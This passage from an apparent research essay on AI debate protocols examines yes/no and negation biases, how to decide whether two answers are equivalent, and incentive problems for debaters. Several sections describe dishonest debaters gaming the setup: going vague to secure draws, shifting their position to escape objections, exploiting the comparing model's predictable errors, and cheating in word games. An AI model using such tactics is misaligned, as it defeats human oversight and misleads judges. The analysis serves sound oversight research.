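All of these are below the 11.6% in the worked example. But if A's original question already had a negative, reversing it can create a double negative, which raised GPT-5.4-mini's error rate to 15.4%. More reasoning didn't reliably help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4's error rate on negated questions rose from 1.4% to 7.7%, largely because it replied "cannot be determined" when there was a definite answer.

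The wording of the negation can matter far more than the choice of model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on short inferences with words such as "probably" and "might", mostly with step-by-step reasoning switched off. It compared questions containing "incorrect" or "invalid" with the same questions using "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 78.5% of the questions correctly with the prefixed words and 17.5% with "not". Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 78.1% to 20.8%. The paper suggests that a question such as "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement, and Sonnet's share of "yes" answers did rise from 23.5% to 84.5%.

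Majority voting would make this kind of error worse. If each copy is right only 17.5% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five copies is right about 4% of the time. Honest copies would then contradict each other whenever one got the plain form and the other got the "not" form.

Hasan and colleagues also measured whether models favour "yes" or "no". They calculated each model's accuracy separately on questions where the correct answer was "yes" and those where it was "no", then took the lower score. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and random guessing scores about 0.5. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 0.5, and the best reached 0.675. Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" so often that it scored 0.095, although its overall accuracy was 54.8%.

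These low scores probably exaggerate the problem, because some of the benchmark's reversed questions are not true opposites of the originals. If Savir might be at the party, it follows neither that he will probably be there nor that this is false, yet the benchmark expects "yes" when it asks whether it is false. Gemma 4 31B got almost all the questions right when they asked whether a conclusion was valid or invalid, which are true opposites.

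Bias towards a word is clearest when no answer is obviously correct. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models on twenty moral dilemmas. Some prompts asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether it opposed the action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 on a scale where −1 means answering "no" to both forms every time. Huang also varied which option came first, and traced −0.70 of this score to the word itself and −0.21 to its position. Turning reasoning on moved the total 0.70 closer to zero.

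Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels doesn't always remove the bias. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had almost no bias (−0.08) in the yes/no format, but with options labeled A and B, it leaned by 0.42 towards whichever option affirmed the question as worded. In a reversal test, this lean would push one copy towards "it is a dog" and the other towards "it is not a dog".

Older models also tended to say "no", at least in English. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts, wording each question in several ways. Llama 3.1 8B said "no" to 1,391 of 3,394 English questions such as "Is this clause valid?" When asked whether it disagreed that the clause was valid, so that "no" meant the opposite, it said "no" to 1,390. It must have contradicted itself on at least 613 of them. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish,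 so a correction developed for one language may not work in another.

Much of the bias appears when a model lacks knowledge or a firm view. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, sorted questions by whether each of four models knew the answer, had it wrong, or lacked the relevant knowledge. The models leaned towards "no" most when they lacked the knowledge. Huang found that the bias was largest on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided and nearly vanished where it had a firm view. On obscure questions, honest copies of a model may therefore default to the same word and contradict each other when one of the questions is reversed.

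But a model can know a fact well and still mishandle its negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight models on open questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When GPT-5.6 Luna had answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 52% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time. Models repeated themselves more often when they were more confident of the original answer. Yoon and colleagues found that negation, in the open models they examined, suppresses the original answer and promotes a favored alternative, but the suppression can be too weak to overcome a strongly held answer. A model might take these odd questions for typos, so the rates may be much lower for yes/no questions in a debate.

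Changing the question's format may be safer than adding a "not". Song and colleagues reduced models' lean towards "no" by asking them to choose between two full statements. Huang let models state their decisions in free text and had a separate model classify them. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both had scored and never assigned opposite decisions to the same response. A debate could also use free-text answers, which would remove the need to reverse the question, but the protocol would then need a reliable way to decide whether B and B* had said the same thing.

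## Deciding whether two answers are the same

A program can instantly check whether two answers match letter for letter, but that test is too strict for a debate. The commenter who raised the "always yes" objection gave the example of B answering "dog" and B* answering "canine". A good protocol would count these as the same answer unless the difference matters.

A list of synonyms can't determine whether "dog" and "canine" are the same answer, because that depends on the debate. If the debate is about whether a family has time for a pet that needs a walk every day, B can use either word. But suppose the debate is about whether a neighbor's pet killed a flock of sheep, and B's early notes say that a dog did it. If A then shows that every dog in the valley was indoors that night, and B replies that the culprit was a canine, which could be a wolf, B has changed its position.

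### Sameness for a purpose

In a debate, two answers are equivalent if any objection that succeeds against one would also succeed against the other. Whether they are equivalent depends on the question and on what the debaters are arguing about. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* to grade exam answers written by language models. They count a response as matching the correct answer if the two are equivalent in meaning or function "in the context of the question".

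Equivalent answers may have no words in common. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives a case where "The early Polish state" and "Poland" mean the same thing, yet they score zero on a standard measure of word overlap. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) mentions "3 hours" and "180 minutes", and angles of 0.5π and 90°, which are equal only if the first is in radians. Identical answers can also have different meanings. B and B* may both say "the iceberg's displacement" when one means the ice alone and the other includes the trapped air.

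A common formal definition is mutual entailment, where each answer implies the other. *Propaganda AI* (2025) defines equivalence this way and has a language model check both directions. This works well for paraphrases but can accept answers that should count as different. In the debate about the list of eight numbers, "64" and "whatever the eight numbers add up to" imply each other, but the judge learns nothing from the second. *Fyan* (2026), which describes a system for translating mathematical texts into a form that computers can check, rejects such matches. It treats two statements as different if getting from one to the other takes a non-trivial argument. For a debate, a sensible limit would be to allow only steps the judge can check unaided.

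Compatibility is much weaker than sameness. "It is a dog" and "it is brown" can both be true, but they are different answers. A protocol that checked only for contradictions would let B and B* pass with any two vague remarks.

One answer may also be a more detailed version of the other. Chandak and colleagues instruct their grading model to accept "Labrador" when the correct answer is "dog", because a response may contain more information than the correct answer but not less. This makes sense in an exam, where the grader knows "dog" is right. But if B* says "dog" and B says "Labrador" after hearing A's objection, B may have invented the extra detail to escape the objection. The grader in a debate would have to check whether the added detail affects the objection.

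The same instructions accept numbers that differ by less than 1%, so 900 liters and 905 liters count as the same answer. That is fine for describing the size of an iceberg, but if the tub has room for only three more liters, the five-liter difference determines whether it overflows.

Small tolerances can also add up. Under the 1% rule, 100 matches 100.9 and 100.9 matches 101.8, but 100 doesn't match 101.8. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) groups answers by asking a model whether two of them give the same answer to the question, and assumes that such chains don't cause problems within a group. They might in a debate, because a debater could shift its position a little in each round. Comparing every later answer with the original snapshot's answer, rather than the most recent one, would prevent this.

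### What a guessing partner measures

In the game with two-person teams, A* guesses which of two unlabeled answers came from B*. The commenter understood this as a more reliable way to detect a difference than comparing strings, because A* should be able to tell who said "canine" only if using that word helps B avoid a difficulty.

Suppose B says "dog" with probability *p* and "canine" otherwise, while B* says "dog" with probability *q*. When the answers are identical, A* can only toss a coin. When they differ, A* attributes "dog" to whoever is more likely to say it. The chance that A* guesses correctly is

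½ + |*p* − *q*| / 2

If B and B* each say "dog" 70% of the time and "canine" otherwise, their words differ 42% of the time, but A* guesses correctly only half the time. If A's attack makes B say "canine" 90% of the time while B* still says "dog" 70% of the time, A* guesses correctly 80% of the time. A*'s accuracy therefore measures how much the later debate changed B's answer, rather than variation that was there from the start.

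But the later debate can change B's wording without changing its meaning. If A has written "canine" throughout, B may have picked up the word, and A* can use that clue to win. A separate model could rewrite both answers in a uniform style before A* sees them, but it would face the original problem of deciding which differences are only stylistic.

### Who gains from a wrong comparison

A comparison can wrongly treat equivalent answers as different (a false difference) or different answers as equivalent (a false sameness).

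Under the rule that A wins if B and B* disagree, treating equivalent answers as different helps A. An honest B then loses because its copy phrased the same thought differently, and a dishonest A can encourage this by asking open questions that invite long answers. Treating different answers as the same helps a dishonest B, which can change what it meant without losing the debate.

Asking more questions helps with random errors, as it did with reversed questions, but it helps less when B changes a single crucial answer. If the comparing model misses that change because both answers are vague, it may miss it again when A repeats the question, so A would have to ask about the same point in a different way.

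Predictable errors do the most harm, as they do with a judge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of the automatic checkers that score models in training, and concluded that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can learn to cause the error. In a debate, A could learn which questions lead B to harmless rewording that the comparing model mistakes for a changed answer, and B could learn which phrases the comparing model accepts as equivalent to almost anything.

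### How well models compare answers

Recent models are good at comparing short factual answers. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), a DeepSeek model agreed with a person on 120 of 124 answers (96.8%) to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test. On 200 constructed cases, half of them equivalent, it was right 195 times. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared questions instead of answers, checking whether two questions asked exactly the same thing. Across 1,072 pairs, human and automatic verdicts agreed 96.9% to 98.0% of the time, depending on the benchmark. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a model's grades matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers.

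High agreement can be misleading when most answers fall into one category. Chandak and colleagues point out that if 70% of answers are correct, a grader that marks everything "correct" agrees with the truth 70% of the time. They therefore use Scott's π, which compares the observed agreement *P*ₒ with the agreement *P*ₑ expected by chance:

π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The grader that marks every answer "correct" scores about −0.18. The 200 constructed cases above avoid the problem differently, since a model that labeled every case "equivalent" would have been right about only half of them.

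Chandak and colleagues found that on competition mathematics, Qwen3 with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when it compared an answer with the correct one, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98. DeepSeek-V3 scored only 0.72 when it had to decide whether an answer was right without seeing the correct one. On science and general-knowledge questions, the better models agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other. This is encouraging for debate, because a model too weak to judge who is right may still be able to tell whether two answers are the same.

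Models do less well on more complicated comparisons. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence* (2026), two experts and a model scored 100 lists of five answers based on how the answers grouped by meaning. The model's score matched the experts' exactly for 66% of the lists and was within one point for 91%. *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agreed with people on 70% of 30 judgments of semantic consistency, and that Gemini 2.0 Flash was wrong about nine of 57 answers.

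When programs with hand-written rules make mistakes, they mostly mark equivalent answers as different. Huang and colleagues found that three such programs rejected an average of 14% of correct mathematical answers, and that the problem grew worse with stronger models, which solve harder questions with more complicated answers. Verdicts also depend heavily on small settings. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that two configurations of the same program library gave opposite verdicts on 49.9% of 31,266 pairs of answers certified as equivalent.

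Such programs occasionally make the opposite error. Gupta and Joshi describe one that accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or more. If two debaters gave counts of primes in that range that differed by one, this program would treat their answers as the same.

When language models misjudge whether two answers are the same, they often accept answers that differ, though not always. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared a rule-based checker with a language model on 500 mathematics problems. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers, including 0.028672 where the expected answer was 448/15625, and wrongly accepted none. The language model wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 recognized equivalent formulas that the rules missed,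 but also gave credit for an incomplete set of solutions.

Huang and colleagues combined the two methods by having a small model recheck only the answers that a rule-based program had rejected. This raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points, and over 98% of the accepted answers were still correct. A debate could use the same arrangement so that fewer equivalent answers are treated as different, but identical wording should not count as a match when the dispute is about what the words mean.

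If one mismatch decides the debate, even a comparison that wrongly reports a difference 3% of the time gives an honest team a 26% chance of losing within ten challenges.

Debates would also involve harder cases than these tests did. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that both human graders considered specific and that had a single correct answer, which left 493 of 800 questions from one test and 126 of 198 from another. They would probably have excluded a question about what "the iceberg" covers. They also did not test answers written to fool the comparing model, such as vague answers or several answers at once, which a dishonest debater would have good reason to give.

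### When both debaters choose the same answer

A protocol also has to compare the debaters' answers at the start to check whether they disagree. In the 2018 game, both debaters may choose the same answer, which leaves nothing to debate.

Demski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, pointed out that the two debaters will give the same answer long before they have learned to find good answers, because both are usually the same neural network. If a model gives its most common answer 90% of the time, two copies will both give it in 81% of debates, whether or not it is true. Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

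Much current work avoids the problem by assigning each debater a side. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes training copies of an AI to argue for "yes" and "no" or for alternative answers. The discussion under Demski's post covered what to do when debaters choose their own answers.

Kovařík suggested allowing the second debater to repeat the first one's answer, which could count as a draw by default. He expected this to give a poor training signal but perhaps a better equilibrium. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a version in which the judge gives each answer a probability of being correct, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The first debater scores *p*₁ − *p*₂ and the second scores *p*₂ − *p*₁, so both score zero if their answers are identical.

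Demski objected that debaters learn nothing from a draw, so training could stall before they find good answers. He had assumed that ties would go to the first debater. That rule forces the second to find a different answer, but it brings back the judge's bias towards whoever answered first. Kosoy replied that a draw's score of zero is only the middle of a scale from −1 to 1, so there is no reason for a learning algorithm to settle there. She granted that debaters with the same answer have no incentive to look for flaws in it.

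Which of them is right depends partly on how often a debater tries something else. Gupta and Joshi describe a common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, that compares several attempts at the same question. Each attempt with reward *r* changes the model in proportion to

(*r* − average reward) / standard deviation

If all eight debates in a group are draws, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. If a debater chooses a different answer in one debate and wins a reward of 1, that attempt scores about 2.6 and the seven draws score about −0.4 each. One win with a different answer can therefore have a strong effect, as Kosoy expected. But a debater first has to try that answer and be able to defend it.

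Draws also give a debater that is likely to lose a reason to be vague. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A debater with a 10% chance of winning has an expected score of −0.8, but it gets 0 if its answer counts as the same as its opponent's. For the list of numbers, it might answer "about 64" and hope that the two answers are wrongly treated as the same.

### Making the debaters disagree

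Shah proposed sampling again whenever the answers match, either on the same question or on a new one. A person or an automated model could decide whether they match. He thought training is probably finished if the debaters almost never disagree.

Demski did not think agreement showed that. If the protocol moves on to a new question when the debaters agree, they never learn from the questions they agree on, including those they both get wrong. If it keeps the same question, it may need many samples to find a disagreement. For example, if a model asked about a holiday says "Bali" 99% of the time and "Alaska" 1% of the time, two copies disagree in about 2% of attempts, so it takes about 50 pairs to find one disagreement.

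Training may also remove the randomness that resampling depends on. Demski gave three reasons why a debater could learn to repeat its usual answer: the right answer may come up too rarely, most of the other unusual answers will be much worse, and a debater that finds the right answer may not yet know how to defend it.

Shah next suggested importance sampling, which chooses rare cases on purpose and then corrects for how rare they are. In the holiday example, the protocol would always give one debater "Bali" and the other "Alaska", then multiply the debate's effect on training by about 0.02, the chance that they would have disagreed anyway. This avoids the wasted samples, but the model doesn't become more likely to explore, because each debate has only a small effect on training.

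The protocol also needs the probability of each answer. A language model can supply the probability of an exact string, but "Alaska", "I'd go to Alaska" and "the 49th state" are different strings. The protocol has to add their probabilities, which again requires a way to tell which answers are equivalent.

Shah also suggested an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability over several answers. Choosing evenly between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, while the 99-to-1 split has only 0.08 bits. The bonus would shrink during training. Demski had earlier worried that pushing the two answers apart, without favoring either debater, would move both away from the best answer and leave both debaters lying. Shrinking the bonus reduces this danger, and Demski agreed that some version of Shah's ideas would probably work. The bonus would still have to reward differences in meaning, since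 a model could otherwise earn it by alternating between "dog" and "canine".

Debaters can get around any rule that requires different answers by rewording the same one. If one debater says "Bali", the other could say "the island of Bali". If the protocol accepts these as different, the judge has to choose between two equally good answers, and the debaters learn to copy whatever irrelevant detail swayed the judge. Automated judges seem prone to being swayed in this way. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' open-ended answers are, reports that reward models (models trained to score answers) can give quite different scores to answers that people like about equally.

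### Hiding who answered first

Another option is to let one debater answer first and require the other to give a different answer, without telling the judge who went first. The second debater may still have to lie, but the judge doesn't know which debater that is. Demski thought this mostly solved his problem.

He worried, though, that the debaters would argue about the order. The first could say that its opponent's answer looks like something a person would choose after seeing the true one. If the debaters can inspect each other's internal activations, the first could even show that the second had read its answer before choosing. Developers may want to give debaters that access because it would help them expose deception, but here it would reveal the order, which the protocol is meant to hide.

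Kosoy proposed separating the choice of answers from the debate, with four AIs:

1. A coin toss makes one of A1 and A2 the proponent and the other the opponent. Only A1 and A2 see the result.
2. A1 and A2 each give an answer and take no further part.
3. B1 and B2 debate the two answers.
4. The judge assigns the answers probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂.

The proponent's reward is the probability that the judge assigns to its answer, and the opponent's reward is the negative of that probability. B1 earns *p*₁ − *p*₂ and B2 earns *p*₂ − *p*₁, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the judge assigns to A1's and A2's answers. For example, if A1 is the proponent, *p*₁ is 0.8 and *p*₂ is 0.3, then A1 earns 0.8, A2 earns −0.8, B1 earns 0.5 and B2 earns −0.5.

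The opponent gains nothing by repeating a good answer, because that would make the judge more confident in the proponent. It does better by giving a rival answer that casts doubt on the proponent's. Kosoy assumed that B1 and B2 could inspect each other but not A1 or A2, so they couldn't prove which answer came from the opponent. They could still argue that one answer looks like a decoy, and the judge might learn to recognize decoys without their help.

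### Debates over unrelated claims

Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, suggested giving up the requirement that debaters answer the same question. Demski described a simplified version. The protocol samples two claims, A and B, which may have nothing to do with each other. Four players then take part:

| Claim | Defender | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A | Team 1 | Team 2 |
| B | Team 2 | Team 1 |

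Each team defends its own claim and attacks the other team's, and the judge decides which team did better. Team 1 might defend "there are six primes up to 16" while Team 2 defends "this contract protects the buyer". The two claims will almost never be the same, so the protocol doesn't have to resample or hide who went first. These rules are close to the ones Barnes and colleagues used.

A system trained this way learns to defend claims rather than answer questions, so a user who wants an answer gives it a claim that leaves the answer open. For example, the claim could be "I will convince you that the first forecast I mention in my defense is the best one for tomorrow." To defend this claim, the system has to name a forecast, and if training has worked, it will name one that can survive criticism. For practical advice, the claim could be "You will build a rocket by following the first suggestion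 in my defense."

Such claims have no fixed meaning until the system fills them in, which complicates cross-examination. The discussion beneath *Writeup* includes a similar question, whether the user should eat whatever the debater thinks the user should eat. A reply noted that under the 2019 rules, a question means whatever a snapshot of the questioner would say it means. The snapshot wouldn't know whether this question is equivalent to "Should I eat potatoes tonight?" It could say only what the question would mean if the debater favored potatoes.

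Demski thought the proposal exposed difficulties that are easy to miss in the usual form of debate. When two debaters answer one question, it may be very hard to say whether their answers differ and whether one excludes the other, even if this seems obvious. For example, a question about large-scale irrigation might get one answer about the flow of water and another about who should benefit from public works, and these may be compatible. With unrelated claims, the judge doesn't have to decide this and only has to compare how well the teams argued.

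Shah agreed that debate's safety doesn't depend on a shared question, because two equally matched players still have a reason to find flaws in each other's arguments. But he thought a shared question makes the answers meaningfully easier to compare, even if still hard.

In the example of the list of numbers, if one debater says 64 and the other says 67, at least one must be wrong, and they can trace the disagreement to a single pair of numbers. Debaters defending unrelated claims have no common point of dispute. If each claim is independently true half the time, both are true or both are false in half of all debates, and the judge must then choose a winner although neither team has the better claim. Even when only one claim is true, its defender may lose because the false claim is much harder to check. Assigning claims at random would stop these problems from favoring either team on average,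 but training would need more debates to overcome the noise.

Kosoy doubted that unrelated claims would fix the judge's bias either. As the debaters improve, a judge who keeps seeing good answers may get used to giving high scores and stop examining the arguments. She thought assigning sides on a yes/no question avoids this problem too.

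## What is lost when answers must be yes or no

A yes/no question with assigned sides avoids most of the trouble of comparing free answers. For a question such as whether the list of eight numbers adds up to 64, a coin toss decides who argues for "yes" and who for "no". Exactly one side is right, so the debaters can't give the same answer and end in a draw that teaches them nothing, and any program can tell the two answers apart. Because the sides are assigned at random, the judge also can't guess who is right from who answered first.

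The timing can also be fair to both sides. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues developed in 2019, the debaters write their opening arguments without seeing each other's, and then write their objections the same way.

A yes/no format always requires somebody to argue for a false answer. It also requires somebody to write the question. "Should I go to Alaska?" comes up only if the asker has thought of Alaska, and a verdict on it gives no information about Bali. Yes/no debates could be used to choose among 100 destinations by repeatedly asking whether the best one is in a given half of the remaining options, which takes up to seven debates. If the judge is right in 90% of debates, all seven verdicts are right only 48% of the time.

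### A player who keeps changing the word

The commenter who raised the "always yes" objection also thought yes/no questions would catch less trickery, and gave the example of a game in which one player thinks of a word and the other asks questions to narrow it down. Whenever the guesser gets close, a cheat can switch to another word that fits every reply so far. A cheat can also choose no word and always give the reply that rules out the fewest words.

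Suppose there are eight possible words.

| | Begins with b | Begins with c |
|---|---|---|
| Animal, three letters | bee | cat |
| Animal, four letters | bear | crab |
| Object, three letters | bus | cup |
| Object, four letters | boat | coat |

B is thinking of "bear". A asks whether the word is an animal (yes) and whether it has three letters (no). A then bets that the word is "bear" and asks whether it begins with b. B switches to "crab" and says no.

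The replies give no sign of cheating, because they all fit "crab." Each of the eight possible sequences of three replies fits exactly one word, so three replies can never contradict each other, however often B changes the word.

Asking both copies for the word does expose the switch. B* reads B's notes from the start of the game and says "bear". B must either say "crab" and disagree with B*, or say "bear" and contradict the reply that the word doesn't begin with b.

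If the notes contain no word, B* has to guess, and has a one in eight chance of picking "crab". The chance rises to one in four after the first reply, when four words still fit, and to one in two after the second, when two still fit, so A should question the earliest snapshot that the rules allow. A rule of always naming the alphabetically first word doesn't help the cheat either, because it commits B to "bear". B can pass reliably only by choosing a word at the start and keeping to it, as an honest player does.

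### Replacing the word with yes/no questions

The commenter thought that no yes/no question could do the same job. Even "Is there a word in B's notes?" fails, because B may have written that there is no word but that B* should pretend there is, in which case both copies say "yes".

A could instead ask B* the same three questions that B answered. If B* has no word and no rule, it has to improvise and matches each of B's replies half the time. It matches all three only one time in eight, the same chance as when it has to name the word. Three yes/no questions can therefore replace the open question against a team that improvises.

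Yes/no questions fail when B and B* both follow a rule for choosing replies, such as basing each one on the number of words in the question. B* can then repeat B's replies exactly, even though neither has a word in mind. The rule helps much less when A asks for the word, because B* doesn't know which questions came later and so can't work out which word B's replies ended up fitting.

To catch this team with yes/no questions, A has to combine many replies. The first three leave only one of the eight words possible, so every further question about the words has one correct reply. A rule that depends on the wording will give that reply about half the time. After ten more questions, the chance that any word still fits all the replies is about 1 in 1,024. The commenter was right about a single yes/no question but not about a long series of them. But somebody has to check the replies against each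 other, which the simple rule of comparing B with B* was supposed to make unnecessary.

Håstad's two-prover game likewise needs both a comparison between the provers and a check that the answers fit together. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) cites a result by Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser that if the first prover lets its answer to one question depend on the others, the comparison will catch it with some positive probability. The comparison only makes the first prover answer each question separately, so the checker must still test whether the answers fit together.

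### Language models that have no word

Language models often play word-guessing games with no word in mind. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) had models choose a secret word while a program guessed letters. After four turns, they split the conversation into several branches. In the first, they asked the model for its word. In the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. All five candidates fitted the letters so far, and one was the word revealed in the first branch. A model passed if it said "yes" to that word and "no" to the other four.

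Four open-weight models passed in only 2% to 12% of 50 games each. The larger GPT-OSS model often failed by saying "yes" to several words, while the smaller one typically said "no" to all of them, including the word it had revealed. Copies that deny every word agree with each other on every yes/no question, so their failure shows only when someone compares the five denials with the revealed word.

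This matters for debate because honest debaters could fail in the same way. Chat systems usually discard a model's hidden reasoning after each turn, so the model has nowhere to keep a word it has chosen. Baldelli and colleagues prove that such a model can't both leave more than one word possible and answer consistently with the word it chose. If "bear" and "crab" both fit the conversation so far, the model's next reply has to be the same whichever word it chose, because the reply depends only on the conversation. The proof assumes that the model could have chosen either word. It doesn't apply to a model that always picks the same word after the same opening, because that model could work the word out again at each turn.

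A private memory mostly solved the problem. When the models rewrote a short private note at every turn, they passed 76% to 100% of the Hangman games. Results varied more when the models played a patient with a hidden illness, and one model passed only 18% of the time even with the note. A protocol that questions snapshots should therefore let debaters keep notes, because otherwise honest debaters will contradict themselves about things they had never settled.

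### What one-bit answers can prove

Complexity theorists have studied exactly how much a prover can establish with yes/no answers, each of which is one bit. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited time questions one or more provers with unlimited computing power.

A one-bit answer can still be convincing. Suppose a prover claims that two colas taste different. The checker secretly tosses a coin to decide which one to pour, then asks the prover which it is. A good taster is always right if the colas differ, but if they are identical, any way of answering is right half the time, even always naming the first cola. The answer is informative because the checker knows which reply is correct and the prover doesn't know the result of the coin toss.

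Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002), in *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*, show that this is essentially all that one prover can do with one bit. Let *c* be the minimum probability that the checker accepts a true claim from an honest prover, and *s* the maximum probability that it accepts a false claim from any prover. For constants with

1 > *c*² > *s* > *c*/2 > 0

the problems that one bit can settle are exactly those in a class called SZK. Every problem in this class amounts to deciding whether two random processes produce very different results or nearly the same ones, as with the colas.

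The last part of the condition is needed because a checker could replace the prover with a coin toss, which would give the best reply half the time. The checker would then accept true claims with probability at least *c*/2. If *s* were clearly lower than that, the checker could tell true claims from false ones without the prover.

A single prover probably can't do much better with a few more bits. One example is the problem of deciding whether three colors are enough for an ordinary map. Goldreich and colleagues prove that if a prover could settle this in a fixed number of rounds, using a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the map's size, many complexity classes that theorists believe to be different would be the same.

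Two provers who can't communicate are far more powerful. Cleve and colleagues describe a game in which the provers claim they can color a ring of points red and blue so that neighbors always differ. This is impossible if the number of points is odd. The checker asks each prover the color of one point, either the same point for both or two neighbors. The replies should match in the first case and differ in the second.

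On a ring of five points there are ten equally likely pairs of questions. Provers who always say "red" pass on five of them. The best strategy is to alternate colors around the ring, which fails on only one pair, where two neighbors have the same color. Provers who do this pass 90% of rounds even though the ring has no valid coloring, but they pass 50 rounds in a row only about 0.5% of the time.

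For harder problems, the gap between honest and dishonest provers' chances of passing is much smaller. Theorem 15 in the paper, which is implicit in Håstad's work, covers proofs in which each prover sends one bit and the checker looks only at whether the bits match. Such proofs can settle every problem in NEXP, the same class that debate with cross-examination reaches. Honest provers pass with probability 12/16 (75%), and dishonest ones with probability at most 11/16 (68.75%) plus any small margin the designer chooses. If the margin raises the dishonest provers' limit to 70%, the checker needs about 1,700 rounds to tell the two apart with a 1% chance of error either way.

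Cleve and colleagues published their results in 2004 and corrected a faulty lemma in the 2010 version. They also show that these proofs cannot verify problems outside EXP if the provers share entangled quantum particles. Copies of a language model on ordinary computers don't share entangled particles, so the NEXP result is the relevant one.

In that result, honest provers fail a quarter of the time. Longer answers can avoid this, since Feige and Lovász proved that two provers can settle every NEXP problem in one round, with honest provers always passing and dishonest ones almost never passing. One-bit answers can't match this unless some widely believed assumptions are false. Cleve, Culf and Taller (2026) note in *XOR Games at Full Tilt* that a computer can work out in polynomial time whether provers with one-bit answers can win a given game every time. This is because each pair of questions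 puts a condition on only two bits, and a computer can quickly check whether a long list of such conditions can all be met at once.

Short answers reduce the reliability of these proofs more than the range of claims they can check. A debate that ends at the first mismatch would be useless here, because honest provers would almost always lose within a few rounds. The proofs also rely on a checker who chooses the questions at random and knows when two replies should match, whereas in a debate the opponent chooses the questions and the judge may not know how the answers should fit together.

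### Questions that deserve "it depends"

All these results assume that every question has a right answer. Misha Yagudin objected that too many complex questions have no simple right answer and deserve a reply such as "it depends" or "both are wrong". Demski relayed this objection in the discussion of how to judge debates.

A commenter on the 2020 writeup gave the example of whether viruses are alive. A virus carries genes and evolves, but it can't reproduce without infecting a cell. The debater assigned "yes" can stress the first fact and the debater assigned "no" can stress the second, so either can win without saying anything false. The verdict then depends on which definition of life the judge prefers, and a debater trained on such verdicts learns to predict the judge's definitions. The commenter thought people had dealt with this question by understanding the complications and no longer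 insisting on a category, but neither debater can win by explaining that.

In the original game that Irving and colleagues proposed, a debater asked whether viruses are alive could have won by describing what viruses can and can't do and explaining why the word "alive" doesn't settle the matter. Demski thought the most useful answers may be those that point out a wrong or vague assumption in the question. He expected debaters limited to yes or no to spend the debate arguing about interpretation.

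Narrower questions sometimes help. "Can a virus reproduce outside a cell?" has a clear answer. So do "Does the displacement of the ice alone increase?" (yes) and "Does the displacement of the ice and the trapped air together increase?" (no). But somebody has to notice the ambiguity first, and three ambiguous words with two readings each can turn one question into eight.

Questions about what to do are harder to break up. The commenter pointed out that someone deciding whether action A or action B is right may conclude that "right" is too vague, but still has to choose one.

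### What a third option would cost

One remedy is to let the judge declare the question ill-posed and call a draw, but a losing debater can then argue for a draw.

Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a draw half a point to each side and a loss nothing. On a clear question, a debater assigned the false side has a 10% chance of winning if it defends that side, which earns it 0.1 points on average. If it instead argues that the question is ill-posed, it gets a draw 40% of the time and otherwise loses, for an average of 0.2 points. The debater will therefore try to make clear questions look confused.

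To remove this incentive, a draw would have to be worth less than a quarter of a point. But if the question really is ill-posed and each debater has an even chance of winning, each expects half a point from pretending that the question is clear and less than a quarter from admitting that it isn't. With these numbers, any score for a draw that is low enough to discourage false claims that a question is ill-posed also discourages true ones.

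The protocol could instead make "ill-posed" a third answer and randomly assign the debaters two of the three. Exactly one of the three is right, so in a third of debates neither debater is assigned the right answer, but the judge still has to reward one of them.

Copies of a model can also avoid contradicting each other more reliably by always answering "it depends" than by always answering "yes". Randomly reversing the question catches copies that always say "yes", because they sometimes affirm both a claim and its negation. It doesn't catch copies that always say "it depends", because if "Are viruses alive?" is ill-posed, then so is "Are viruses not alive?"

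Under a stricter rule, a debater who says "it depends" would lose unless they also said what it depends on and gave the answer in each case. For viruses, the debater might say that they are alive if evolving is enough, and not alive if life requires reproducing independently. The opponent could then challenge either part. This seems the best of these options, but the answers are no longer yes or no, so the protocol again needs a way to tell when two of them are the same.

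The commenter on viruses also argued that, in theory, debate can settle a smaller range of problems if debaters may reject the question. Counting a tie as a settled debate might formally preserve the PSPACE result, but the judge would then learn nothing from the many debates that ended in ties.

### Packing an open answer into a "yes"

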